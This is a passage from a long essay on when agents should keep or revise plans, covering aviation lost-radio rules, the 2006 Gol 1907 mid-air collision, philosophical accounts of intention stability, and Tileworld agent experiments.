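Under the international rule, in Annex 2 of ICAO (the United Nations agency for civil aviation), pilots on instruments also use the filed altitudes, but only after a delay. Where controllers don't use radar, pilots keep their last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes after they fail to report their position at a compulsory reporting point, then change to the speeds and levels in the filed plan. In both phases, they climb if the minimum safe altitude is higher.

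Where controllers do use radar, the delay is 7 minutes, according to the wording of Annex 2 in *ICAO Radio Failure Procedures*, a discussion on a pilots' forum. The delay starts when the aircraft reaches its last assigned level, when it misses a compulsory report, or when the pilots set the *transponder* to code 7600, whichever is latest. A transponder answers radar signals with an identity code and the aircraft's altitude, and 7600 means that the radio has failed.

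The European Union now uses the same period whether or not controllers have radar. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/404* (2024), which has applied since 1 May 2025, the aircraft keeps its last speed and level for 20 minutes. OPSGROUP's *Europe updates lost comms and emergency descent rules* explains that the longer period gives controllers more time to work out where the aircraft is.

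When this timer expires, the aircraft switches from one known plan to another and keeps flying, whereas the timer on a silent train makes it brake.

### Why the aircraft should do what others expect

Controllers can't talk to the aircraft, but they can move other traffic out of its way if they know where it will go. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, states that controllers act on the assumption that the pilot is following section 91.185. The European Commission regulation contains the same assumption.

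Unlike Bewley's agent or a predictive controller, a pilot without a radio keeps the old plan because other people are acting on it. Suppose the aircraft is at 37,000 feet and every forecast on board shows smoother air at 36,000. Descending could cause a collision, because a controller may have put oncoming traffic at 36,000. Suitably equipped aircraft at these heights can pass with only 1,000 feet between them vertically.

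The closest an aircraft can come to stopping is to circle, but circling burns fuel and occupies a level that the controller may have given to another aircraft. The European procedure therefore has the aircraft circle only near the end of the flight, over a navigation point that serves the destination, until it is time to descend. The aircraft should then land within 30 minutes of its estimated arrival time or its last acknowledged approach time, whichever is later.

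Pilots who can see other aircraft have less need to be predictable, so they may leave the plan and land at the nearest suitable airfield. In the EU, pilots who leave an instrument flight plan to do this now set code 7601 instead of 7600, so that controllers know to stop expecting the old route. According to the FAA manual, no regulation can cover every radio failure, and pilots may break the rules as far as an emergency requires.

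### The flight of the Legacy

On 29 September 2006, two American pilots and five passengers left São José dos Campos in a new Embraer Legacy business jet. They were taking it to Florida for its owner, ExcelAire, with a stop at Manaus. CENIPA (2008), Brazil's accident investigation centre, reconstructed the flight from recordings and radar data.

The filed plan gave three *flight levels*, which are altitudes in hundreds of feet. The jet would fly at 370, or about 37,000 feet, as far as Brasília. There it would join an airway with traffic in both directions and descend to 360. At a point called TERES it would climb to 380 for the rest of the flight to Manaus. An Embraer employee had prepared the plan with a flight-planning company's software, and the pilots received a copy after they had boarded.

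The ground controller gave the pilots a shortened clearance to Manaus airport at flight level 370, followed by the first part of the route. He did not mention flight levels 360 or 380. The pilots understood that they were to stay at 370 all the way to Manaus, and CENIPA agreed that the message, as transmitted, authorised them to do so.

The times below are in Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
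| 18:51 | The pilots have their last two-way contact with the Brasília control centre |
| 18:58 | The Legacy passes Brasília and stays at 370 |
| 19:02 | Its transponder stops transmitting |
| 19:15–19:18 | A new controller takes over and hears from his colleague that the jet is at 360 |
| 19:23 | Brasília makes the last transmission to another aircraft that the Legacy could pick up |
| 19:27 | Brasília starts calling the Legacy and gets no reply |
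| 19:37 | The Legacy passes TERES, still at 370 |
| 19:48 | The co-pilot starts calling and gets no reply |
| 19:53 | Brasília hands the flight over to the next control centre as being at 360 |
| 19:56:54 | The Legacy collides with a Boeing 737 at 370 |

The Boeing, Gol flight 1907, was flying the other way along the same airway. Its filed level was 410, but before departure its co-pilot asked whether 370 was possible, saying 410 would also do, and the controller in Manaus gave him 370. The two aircraft's left wings collided. The Boeing lost about a third of its left wing and broke up, killing all 154 people on board. The Legacy's pilots landed their damaged jet at a military airfield, and nobody on it was hurt.

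### How the display misled the controllers

The sector 5 controller, who was responsible for the airspace around Brasília, should have told the pilots to descend at Brasília. But he handed them to his colleague in sector 7 about 52 nautical miles before the city, although sector 5 extended some 30 miles beyond it. He didn't mention the change of level to the pilots or to his colleague.

As the Legacy passed Brasília, the label beside it on the radar screen read "370=360". The first number was the altitude from its transponder. The second normally showed the level a controller had cleared the aircraft to fly, but the software had replaced that with the next level in the filed plan. In its *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident*, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in the investigation, called this design a latent error because cleared and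 requested levels looked the same. The sector 7 controller probably assumed that somebody had already cleared the jet to 360.

Four minutes later the transponder stopped transmitting, so controllers no longer had the exact altitude. The screen automatically replaced it with a rough estimate from another radar, marked with a "Z". Controllers weren't supposed to use these estimates to keep civil aircraft apart. By coincidence, the estimates seemed to show a descent, which fitted what the controller already believed.

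The loss of the transponder should also have made the controllers more cautious. Aircraft may pass with 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they have a working transponder and two-way radio contact. Otherwise they must be 2,000 feet apart. The Legacy had neither by the end, but the controllers in Brasília kept planning for 1,000 feet. The NTSB team notes that they could have asked the next centre to change the Boeing's level, which would have removed the risk even without restoring the full 2,000 feet.

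The transponder also supplied the jet's collision-avoidance system. With it off, neither crew got a warning.

### Did the crew know that they had lost contact?

For most of the time they were out of contact, the pilots didn't know it. After 18:51, they made no call for 57 minutes. Until 19:13 they were busy with a laptop, working out whether they could land at Manaus, where part of the runway was closed, and take off again with enough fuel. They could also hear controllers talking to other aircraft, so the radio seemed to be working normally. The NTSB team notes that the US and international rules set out what to do after losing contact but give no test for when that has happened. There was also no standard for how often a crew under radar control should check that it was still in contact.

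The co-pilot discovered the radio problem at about 19:48, while he was alone in the cockpit. He tried 11 times to reach a controller, on several frequencies. At 19:53 he heard Brasília give him two new frequencies, but he didn't catch all the digits, and nobody answered when he asked for them again. So he knew for the last eight or nine minutes before the collision that he was having trouble reaching anyone, but he doesn't seem to have treated it as a radio failure. When the transponder came back after the collision, it was still sending the jet's original code rather than 7600, the code for radio failure.

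The controllers had known for longer, because they had been calling without success since 19:27. They never tried the emergency frequency or asked another aircraft to pass on a message, and they didn't tell the next centre that they had lost contact.

### What each rule would have required

The outcome depends on when the crew recognised the failure. The table shows where the Legacy would have been at the moment of the collision if the pilots had set code 7600 at one of two times and then followed each rule. It assumes they had to stay on instruments. The 20-minute rule is the current European one, which did not exist in 2006.

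| When the crew sets 7600 | US rule | International rule, 7 minutes | EU rule, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:23, when they could last hear Brasília | 370 | 380 | 380 |
| 19:48, when the co-pilot started calling | 370 | Climbing to 380 | 370 |

Under the US rule, the Legacy stays at flight level 370 in both cases, so pilots who followed the rule correctly would still have flown into the Boeing's path. Flight level 370 was the last assigned level, it was well above the minimum, and no controller had told the pilots to expect another one.

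Under the international rule, the jet would have changed altitude, because the rule eventually requires the crew to fly the levels in the filed flight plan. If the 7-minute wait had started at 19:23, the Legacy would have descended to flight level 360 at about 19:30 and climbed to 380 at TERES. If the wait had started at 19:48, the jet would have begun climbing between one and two minutes before the collision, which might have been just enough to avoid it. The European rule's 20-minute wait would have worked if it had started at 19:23, but if it had started at 19:48, it would have lasted until 20:08, after the collision.

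This one case doesn't show that 7 minutes is the better period. If the filed level had been the dangerous one, the longer delay would have given the controllers more time to move other traffic away from it. The length of the period also matters less here than its late start, and none of these rules would have started it while the crew thought the radio was fine. Setting 7600 might also have helped the crew notice that the transponder was in standby, since pilots select the code on the same small panel that showed this.

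### What the investigators concluded

CENIPA did not rank the causes. According to its list of failures, as carried by the air accident archive BAAA, the Legacy's crew planned the flight inadequately, didn't know the filed plan well enough, unintentionally switched off the transponder without noticing, and were slow to recognise the communication problem. CENIPA found no failures by the Boeing's crew. It also faulted the incomplete clearance and the handovers between controllers. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) summarised the report as attributing the accident partly to a loss of situational awareness among both the pilots and the controllers.

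The American team accepted most of the facts but emphasized different causes. The NTSB's *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* gives the probable cause as both aircraft following clearances that directed them along the same airway, in opposite directions, at the same level. The team blamed a combination of individual and institutional failures in air traffic control, and listed the inactive transponder and poor communication as contributing factors. It did not think the evidence fully supported naming the crew's planning as a direct contributor, since the pilots had flown exactly the route and level that controllers gave them.

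The two sides also disagreed about what the pilots should have noticed. By convention, aircraft flying northwest on that airway used even levels, such as 360 and 380. CENIPA thought the crew could have queried 370 when they turned at Brasília. The Americans replied that the convention doesn't bind pilots in controlled airspace, who must keep their assigned level. But they agreed that the crew had spent about an hour at an unusual level without recognising that it was worth querying. That criticism seems fairer, since the Legacy could still pick up Brasília's transmissions for 25 minutes after the turn, and a single call asking whether 370 was correct might well have prevented the accident.

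Neither investigation established exactly how the transponder went off. After tests, CENIPA ruled out the laptop and the captain's foot, which left an accidental switch-off while one of the pilots was using the control panel as the remaining explanation. The NTSB team thought a foot resting on top of the footrest guard could still have switched it off.

### Two versions of one plan

No controller withdrew or replaced the Legacy's last approved plan, so it never went out of date in the usual sense, but the pilots and the controllers had different versions of it. The pilots' version kept the jet at 370 to Manaus, while in the controllers' version it had gone down to 360. Each side thought the other had the same version, the pilots because they had read back their clearance and the controllers because of a number on the screen. By the time of the last handover, the filed plan called for 380,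 so Brasília's 360 was wrong by that standard as well.

Continuing on the last clearance is supposed to be safe because others can predict it. Here the pilots did so, but the controllers planned around an expected altitude that was 1,000 feet from the aircraft's actual one. The rules for lost contact can't fix this, because they depend on both sides knowing what the last clearance was. The international rule would have helped mainly because it eventually replaces the disputed clearance with the filed plan, which both sides had. Even then, the pilots would have needed to know their filed levels, and CENIPA found that they couldn't interpret the level changes on the form.

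Some of the current European wording reduces the chance that the pilots and the controller follow different plans. The aircraft follows the last route clearance that it has "received and acknowledged", so a message that never arrived doesn't count. If a controller suspects a failure, he first checks whether the pilots can still hear him, for example by asking them to change their transponder signal. If they can, he can keep issuing clearances and use the signal as an acknowledgement. If nobody can reach the aircraft, he normally may not broadcast a new clearance in the hope that the pilots hear it, because he would then be unsure which plan they were following.

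Acknowledgement would not have been enough for the Legacy, however, because the message its pilots acknowledged, "flight level 370", did not specify how far along the route that level applied. ICAO's guidance to controllers already stressed naming the point where a level ends if it covers only part of the route.

Differences between national rules can produce the same problem on a smaller scale. According to FlightGlobal, Britain has kept the 7-minute period, and regulators warn that crews might use the EU procedure in British airspace. From the 7th to the 20th minute, such a crew would still be at the last assigned level while the controller expected it to be at the level in its flight plan.

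Even a shared plan offers little protection if controllers have lost track of the aircraft. In July 2023, a Boeing 737 flew near Paris with a failed transponder that its crew hadn't noticed. AeroInside's *Albastar B738 near Paris on Jul 21st 2023, radar contact lost* reports that controllers deleted the marker for its track without looking into why it had appeared. The crew followed the planned route but didn't report at a compulsory point, and entered the next sector without radio or radar contact. A few minutes later, the Boeing passed 2.6 nautical miles from an Embraer 190 at the same level. The Embraer's crew saw it cross in front of them.

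## Human intentions: when it is rational not to reconsider

The Legacy's pilots apparently didn't ask themselves whether flight level 370 was still right. As far as they were concerned, they had settled the question before take-off. People treat most of their plans this way, and philosophers disagree about when it is rational.

Michael Bratman set out the most influential account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argues that people have limited time and attention and can't work out afresh at every moment what to do, so they settle some questions in advance. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, explains the theory with the example of a woman who decides to visit Japan next month. Once she has decided, she can buy tickets, book a hotel and tell her colleagues, who can arrange their own holidays around hers. She would lose these benefits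 if she reopened the question every morning. Keeping the intention is therefore what Bratman calls the "default option", though new information or a change in what she wants can still lead her to reconsider.

Bratman gives three reasons for this stability. First, acting on a plan often makes it more sensible to continue, because each step brings the goal nearer and takes the person further from rival goals. He calls this the *snowball effect*. Second, reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans that depend on the original one. Third, because people have limited attention, they have to rely on habits to decide when to reconsider, and these habits work better if they favour keeping the plan.

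Bratman at first called this resistance to reconsideration "inertia", the same word Bewley used for his assumption. But Bewley's inertia takes effect after the agent has compared the options, whereas Bratman's keeps the agent from comparing them.

### Judging the habit instead of the case

Sometimes a person deliberately decides not to reconsider. The traveller hears of a cheap fare to Mexico, wonders whether to look into it, and concludes that it isn't worth an evening. We can judge that decision directly by comparing the likely gain with the time needed to look into the fare. More often she doesn't think about it, because she habitually ignores such offers once she has a plan. Bratman notes that these habits vary widely. Some people reconsider a plan when events differ slightly from what they expected, and others only after something like an earthquake.

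For the habitual cases, Bratman uses a *two-tier* justification. At the upper tier, a habit is justified if it serves the person well over time, and at the lower tier, her choice in a particular case is justified if she was acting on a good habit. Suppose that checking an offer takes an hour, and that one offer in 50 would save her the equivalent of 20 hours. Checking all 50 would take 50 hours and save 20, so ignoring them is the better habit, and she is rational to ignore even the one offer that she would have been glad to take. Similarly, whether the Legacy's pilots had good enough habits of checking matters more than whether they should have queried their level at a particular minute.

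The justification has a known weak point. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to moral theories that judge acts by rules and rules by their results. He thought that someone who follows a generally useful rule, despite seeing that breaking it would do more good this time, is guilty of rule-worship. The same charge seems to apply to someone who sticks to a plan out of a generally useful habit, despite seeing that another plan is better.

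Bratman tries to block it by restricting the two-tier justification to cases where the person doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider. If the traveller ignores the good offer out of habit, she never notices that it is better, so she isn't following a rule against her own judgement. The philosopher Edward McClennen suggested an unrestricted version. Bratman thinks that version is wrong for reflective people, but conjectures that it may suit the design of artificial planners with limited resources.

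Makowski thinks Bratman's three supports favour keeping plans too strongly. He proposes another norm, *plasticity*, under which planners should consider their plans alongside the demands of their surroundings. Plasticity matters most where conditions are unstable and people often drop intentions without reconsidering them.

### Resolutions against a foreseen change of mind

People sometimes know that their preferences will change before the time comes to act. In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts quotes Bratman's example of Ann, who enjoys beer at dinner and a book afterwards but can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she always prefers a second, and after dinner she prefers the book again. Nothing unexpected happens, so she has no new information to justify changing her plan. Yet if she stops at one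 beer, she acts against her preference at that moment.

Bratman's answer is a *no-regret condition*. Ann should keep to her plan if she will be glad afterwards that she did, and would otherwise wish that she had. The condition still lets people drop pointless plans. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes severe nausea but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By noon you have no reason to drink and would regret it if you did, so the condition doesn't support keeping to the plan.

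Richard Holton summarises a different account in his online *Bibliography*. He argues that temptation often changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. After one beer, Ann may sincerely believe that a second would be best, so it is harder to see how refusing it could be rational. Holton replies that she can leave closed the questions of what she will do and what it would be best to do. Her change of belief then remains "merely potential", and she doesn't act against any judgement she has actually made.

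Holton defines a *resolution* as a pair of intentions. For example, Ann intends to have one beer, and she also intends not to let a later craving change that. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the added intention as easily as the original one. This seems right about Ann, since the thought that one more beer won't hurt is also a reason not to be strict with herself. Holton's account may explain how people resist when they avoid thinking about the matter, but it is much less help once they have started thinking about it.

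### Can an earlier decision bind a later self?

Both accounts imply that a person can rationally carry out a decision that she would reverse if she reconsidered it. Critics doubt that having made a decision can make this rational.

One objection is that deciding to do something doesn't make it worth doing. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, imagines that you have no reason for or against some act and happen to decide on it. If intentions were reasons, you would now have a reason for the act and none against it, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this result. The objection is even stronger when the reasons against an act slightly outweigh the reasons for it, because deciding on the act could then make it the right thing to do. Broome calls this the *bootstrapping objection* and credits it to Bratman himself. Bratman's two-tier argument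 largely avoids it, because a good habit justifies not reopening a question and doesn't add a reason for the act.

Brian Hedden goes further and argues for *time-slice rationality*, the view that no basic requirement of rationality links one moment to another, so what a person should do now depends only on her present state of mind. If two people have exactly the same beliefs, desires and apparent memories at noon, rationality requires the same of both, even if only one of them really decided yesterday to go to Paris.

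Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, also attacks money-pump arguments, which draw conclusions about rational preferences from premises about how rational agents behave over time. Bewley had counted protection against a money pump as an advantage of inertia. The agent that paid two fees to end up with its original plan lost money, but if Hedden is right, that doesn't show that either of its choices was irrational. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends the time-slice view too, and suggests that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. An intention isn't a real commitment if the person can still decide otherwise when the time comes.

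Much of Bratman's account is compatible with these arguments. The traveller's non-refundable ticket and the time it would take her to think again are facts about the present, and so is her intention while she has it. The time-slice view rules out only a basic requirement to keep to a decision because she once made it.

Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why a person should keep to a plan in a particular case. He also argues that the norm of stability tracks part of what it takes for planners to govern their own lives over time, which supports what he calls a modest plan conservatism. The argument should appeal to people who want to govern their lives this way, but a follower of Hedden can still ask why it would be irrational not to want that.

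Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the same difficulty. If Ann's view at dinner differs from her view beforehand, it seems the view at dinner should count, because that is when she acts. Hinchman answers that forming an intention is like telling a story. The self who will act is a character, and the audience is a still later self who looks back. Ann can expect to keep to one beer because the evening as a whole will make sense to her afterwards, even if refusing the second beer feels absurd at the time. The toxin puzzle has no such story. You can't intend to drink the toxin, because you expect to feel like an idiot afterwards for having drunk it.

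Hinchman uses a far-fetched case to show that a plan can be stable even if the person expects to regret it. Someone is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents permanently. He plans to spend a week showing them his love before he joins. He knows he will always regret that week, but he can still form the intention and keep it, because he doesn't think the regret will be fair. The audience for his story is an imagined self who can still appreciate what he owes his parents.

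This is a plausible account of how people can trust an earlier decision without checking it. But Hinchman says he is mainly explaining the authority that people claim when they form an intention, and he only sketches why it would be rational to follow through later. Hedden's objection is about that later moment, so the reply only partly answers it.

### An open question with no answer

Bratman's main defence of not reconsidering applies when the agent leaves the question closed, but an agent whose replanning is blocked has already opened it. The hospital robot did so when it compared the main corridor with the service passage. Because it has already deliberated, it can no longer save the effort of doing so, and it cannot use Holton's method of not asking what is best.

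Hinchman's account doesn't clearly cover the robot either. He holds that an earlier decision keeps its authority if the person doesn't deliberate again and loses it if she does and changes her mind, but the robot has deliberated again without reaching a verdict.

A closer human case is a choice between *incommensurable* options. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, uses Broome's definition, in which there are reasons for each option but neither set of reasons outweighs the other because they have no common unit of measurement. Like Bewley's unranked options, incommensurable options are not tied, so a small disadvantage to switching may not decide between them.

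Altner adapts a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. Paula, a French student at the start of the German occupation, must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with her elderly mother. Some invented scores can show what she could lose by wavering. Suppose she scores each plan separately for its value to her country and to her mother, and has no way to convert one score into the other. Joining scores 12 for her country and 7 for her mother, to whom she could send her pay. Staying scores 7 for her country and 12 for her mother. Each change of plan takes 2 points off both scores, because she loses time, money and other people's trust.

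| Changes so far | Current plan | Value to her country | Value to her mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Join | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | Stay | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | Join | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | Stay | 1 | 6 |

Each time she changes plans, she gains 3 points on one scale and loses 7 on the other, so changing is neither better nor worse than carrying on. But after three changes, she is worse off on both scales than if she had kept to either plan from the start. Her loss has the same structure as the money pump, with two scales in place of two models. In Altner's version, Paula keeps changing her mind until she can no longer carry out either plan.

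Bratman credits Broome with the seminal discussion of a similar case, that of Abraham, whom God commanded to sacrifice his son Isaac. In this case, even one change of mind can do harm. If Abraham sets out and then turns back at the foot of the mountain, he has disobeyed God and also put Isaac through the journey, which is worse than refusing at home.

### What could rule out the switching?

On the time-slice view, Paula may have made no mistake at any point. Whenever she chooses, the points she has already lost are gone under both plans, and the two plans are still unranked. She has one reason to stop changing plans which depends only on her present state of mind. If she expects one change to lead to two more, she can expect 12 and 7 from carrying on and 1 and 6 from changing, so carrying on is better on both scales. But she would have to predict her own wavering, and each change may feel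 final when she makes it.

Broome later proposed *Persistence of Intention*, a rule that does link one moment to another. It requires a person who intends to do something to go on intending it unless she reconsiders, believes she has done it, or believes it is impossible. Under this rule, it would be irrational for Paula simply to forget her intention, but regret leads her to reconsider it each time. Reconsidering releases her from the old intention, so she can switch as often as she likes without breaking the rule. Altner concludes that Broome's theory can't explain how an *act of will*, a decision that the reasons alone don't lead to, could settle Paula's choice.

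Altner considers a reply on Broome's behalf. After enough changes, Paula might decide that constant deliberation is too burdensome and that she ought not to reconsider. But suppose her mother's health then gets much worse, so that staying is clearly right. A firm intention not to reconsider would keep Paula to the wrong plan. She could allow an exception for relevant news, but she can't list all such news in advance, so she needs a test for recognising it.

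According to Altner, two existing tests fail here. Luca Ferrero's test is whether the person would reach the same decision if she deliberated now. Someone choosing between incommensurable options might decide differently each time, so under this test Paula could keep switching. David Gauthier's test is whether she would originally have regarded her plan as better than the best alternative if she had known how things have turned out. For Paula neither plan is better, so the test gives her no reason to keep the one she has.

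On Altner's own test, a person should reconsider if and only if she has learned something that seems to be a reason to do so and that would have changed her original conclusion about what she ought to do, had she expected it. Paula originally concluded that she ought to do one or the other. Expecting some regret wouldn't have changed that conclusion, so she shouldn't reconsider because of regret alone. Her mother's illness is a reason to reconsider, because she would have reached a different conclusion if she had expected it. Altner doesn't apply the test to people who decided against their own judgement, because it would then protect a decision from reconsideration even though it was irrational from the beginning.

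Holton's work on choice suggests how people may stop wavering in practice. He describes choice as the capacity to form an intention without first judging which action is best, and says the judgement often follows the choice. If Paula joins the Free French and comes to believe this was right, she will no longer see the options as unranked. That would end her switching, though it wouldn't show that she had chosen the better plan.

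### Back in the corridor

Unlike Paula, who had to choose without a verdict, the hospital robot started with all three of its models ranking the main corridor first. If those models had included the bed at departure, the second would have ranked the service passage higher and the plan would not have passed. By Altner's test, the robot was therefore right to reconsider. Altner makes no claim about how to deliberate after that, and the robot's deliberation has produced no verdict.

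Like Paula at the start, the robot now has options it can't rank. The argument against switching supports choosing one and keeping to it until something relevant changes, but it doesn't favour the old plan over the others. If the robot turns back, drives for a minute, then turns round again without any new information, it loses about two minutes on every model. So once it has turned back, it has as much reason to keep going that way as it would have had to keep to the corridor. A robot that has chosen to stop and wait has the same reason to go on waiting.

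The times in the robot's table start from its present position, so they already include the snowball effect, the advantage the old plan gains because the robot is halfway along the corridor. Counting that progress again would be a mistake. The old plan deserves extra weight only if the table leaves something out, for example if porters have cleared the way for the robot, as controllers do for an aircraft without a radio.

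## Tileworld: testing how long an agent should keep its plan

Bratman argues for leaving settled questions closed partly because he expects an agent that seldom reconsiders to do better over time than one that constantly does. This is hard to test on people, because nobody can set their habits at will. A researcher can choose exactly how readily a simulated agent reconsiders, run it thousands of times and compare the scores.

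### A filter and an override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the idea into a design for artificial agents. One drawback of thinking for such an agent is that the world may change in the meantime and make its conclusions wrong. An agent that intends to go to an afternoon meeting has to work out how to get there, but it doesn't have to consider options that would make it miss the meeting.

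In the design, a *compatibility filter* compares each new option with the agent's existing plans and blocks any option that conflicts with them. The others go on to *deliberation*, where the agent weighs options against each other. With only this filter, the agent would ignore every better option that conflicted with its plans, so a second test, the *filter override*, runs alongside it. If one of the override's conditions applies to a blocked option, the agent deliberates between that option and the part of the plan it conflicts with. The agent may still keep the plan.

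Both tests must take much less computation than deliberation, or using them would save the agent nothing. Such quick tests make mistakes, which Bratman and colleagues illustrate with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube, expecting the old one to be burnt out.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Outcome | Was that worthwhile? |
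|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turns it up and saves a tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, which is slightly better | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Replaces the tube as planned | Yes |
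| A spare tube, slightly better, and an easy comparison | No | Uses the worse tube | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | No | Uses the worse tube | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call the agent *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't. A more sensitive override makes Rosie waste more time reconsidering but miss fewer opportunities. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up. If two tubes are nearly alike, it should probably fit the one in its hand. No override can avoid every mistake, because one that triggered reconsideration only when the agent was going to make a worthwhile change would already have to contain the result of the agent's deliberation.

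### The grid

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette tested a version of this design in a simulation. An agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a square grid, while new holes keep appearing. They hypothesized that the right strategy would depend largely on the agent's surroundings.

Their override looks only at points. As Cariani describes it, the agent reconsiders if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

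where the researcher sets v. Deliberation can use a fuller measure, the hole's "likely value". This is its points divided by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed.

Suppose the agent is heading for a 6-point hole that is 4 steps away and needs one tile, 3 steps from the hole. Its likely value is 6/(4 + 6), or 0.6. With v set at 1, an 8-point hole triggers the override, so the agent deliberates about it. But if that hole is 8 steps away and its tile is 6 steps from it, its likely value is only 8/(8 + 12), or 0.4, and the deliberation yields no better option. A 5-point hole one step away, with a tile 2 steps from it, has the highest likely value of the three, 5/(1 + 4), or 1, but doesn't trigger the override.

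### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, replaced the override with a schedule. They used a simplified Tileworld and, by Cariani's account, compared three types of agent. The bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, the cautious agent reconsiders at every tick of the clock, and the third reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks. "Bold" and "cautious" describe permanent policies here, whereas Bratman and colleagues applied the words to single occasions. Cariani dislikes the new usage and calls the bold agent "stubborn". The bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds because it wasted no time on deliberation, and the cautious agent did best in worlds that changed very fast.

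The cautious agent's disadvantage grows quickly as planning takes longer. If making a plan takes p time steps and the hole is 10 moves away, the bold agent needs p + 10 time steps to reach it. The cautious agent, which plans again before every move, needs 10 × (p + 1).

| Steps needed to make a plan | Bold agent arrives after | Cautious agent arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
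| 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 50 |

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, repeated the comparison of bold and cautious agents with these four planning costs. Their grid measured 20 by 20, and the agent scored 10 points for each hole it reached, without pushing any tiles. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks. They varied *dynamism*, the speed of the world relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score as a share of the highest score possible in principle.

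When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and worse beyond that. If hole lifetimes are measured on the world's clock, a hole at that dynamism lasts roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, so on a grid this size it may well vanish before the agent reaches it. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, as one would expect from the table.

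The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is odd, because planning took no time, which should have removed the other agent's disadvantage. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it makes intuitive sense to keep a plan when little is likely to change. Part of the reason may be that these agents, when they deliberate, always choose the nearest hole, which isn't necessarily the best one to visit first, so a new choice can be worse than the old one.

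### A replication in a richer world

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's test but gave the agent more to think about. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and a matching tile earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned fuel faster, and it had to refuel at a filling station. Pollack also replaced the schedule with the original filter. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

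More committed agents tended to do better, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The table compares the most committed agent with the least committed one. The t value is the gap between their average scores relative to the variation between trials.

| Rate of change | t | Chance of such a result if commitment made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | under 15% |
| 5 | 3.1 | under 0.25% |
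| 10 | 5.7 | under 0.05% |
| 20 | 7.0 | under 0.05% |
| 30 | 4.9 | under 0.05% |
| 50 | 2.3 | under 2% |
| 60 | 0.7 | under 25% |

The committed agent scored higher at every speed, but its lead at the slowest and fastest speeds could easily have been due to chance. In the slowest world, an agent could sometimes finish every task whatever its policy, and scores varied widely. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. As the world sped up, the lead grew and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two effects of higher speed. Time spent thinking hurts the agent's score more, which favours commitment, but each missed opportunity also hurts it more, because the agent can complete a smaller share of the tasks on offer.

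Pollack's cautious agent never overtook the committed one, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's did. The two results may be compatible. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent pulled ahead at a dynamism of 28 when planning took no time, so commitment saved no thinking time. Pollack's most committed agent also reconsidered occasionally, so it could still catch some opportunities that a strictly bold agent would miss. The two studies also measured rates of change on different scales.

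### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

If the best policy depends on how fast the world changes, a designer who doesn't know that speed in advance can't choose well. Bratman and colleagues had already suggested that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

Schut and Wooldridge built an adaptive agent on a different principle. It treats deliberation as one more action, with a value to compare with that of the next step in the plan. In general, the value of deliberating is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the cost of the time. For Tileworld they reduced this to a simple rule. The agent carries on if

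steps to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the chosen hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. With one new hole, the right-hand side is 10 and the agent carries on. With two it is 5, and the agent deliberates. The agent doesn't see holes appear. It works out the number from the rate at which they do, which the researchers told it.

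When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both fixed policies at every speed. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it outperformed the bold agent in this case too, which is true only if making fewer moves is an advantage.

They also found that the adaptive agent kept its plans for a shorter time when planning took longer. One would expect the opposite from a policy that saves thinking time. They attribute this to more happening while the agent plans, so that it needs to plan again sooner. But the rule they used in Tileworld has no penalty for planning, although the general model has one. During a long planning period more holes appear, the right-hand side of the rule shrinks, and the agent deliberates again. The finding may therefore reflect this rule more than sensible behaviour.

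### Cariani's test

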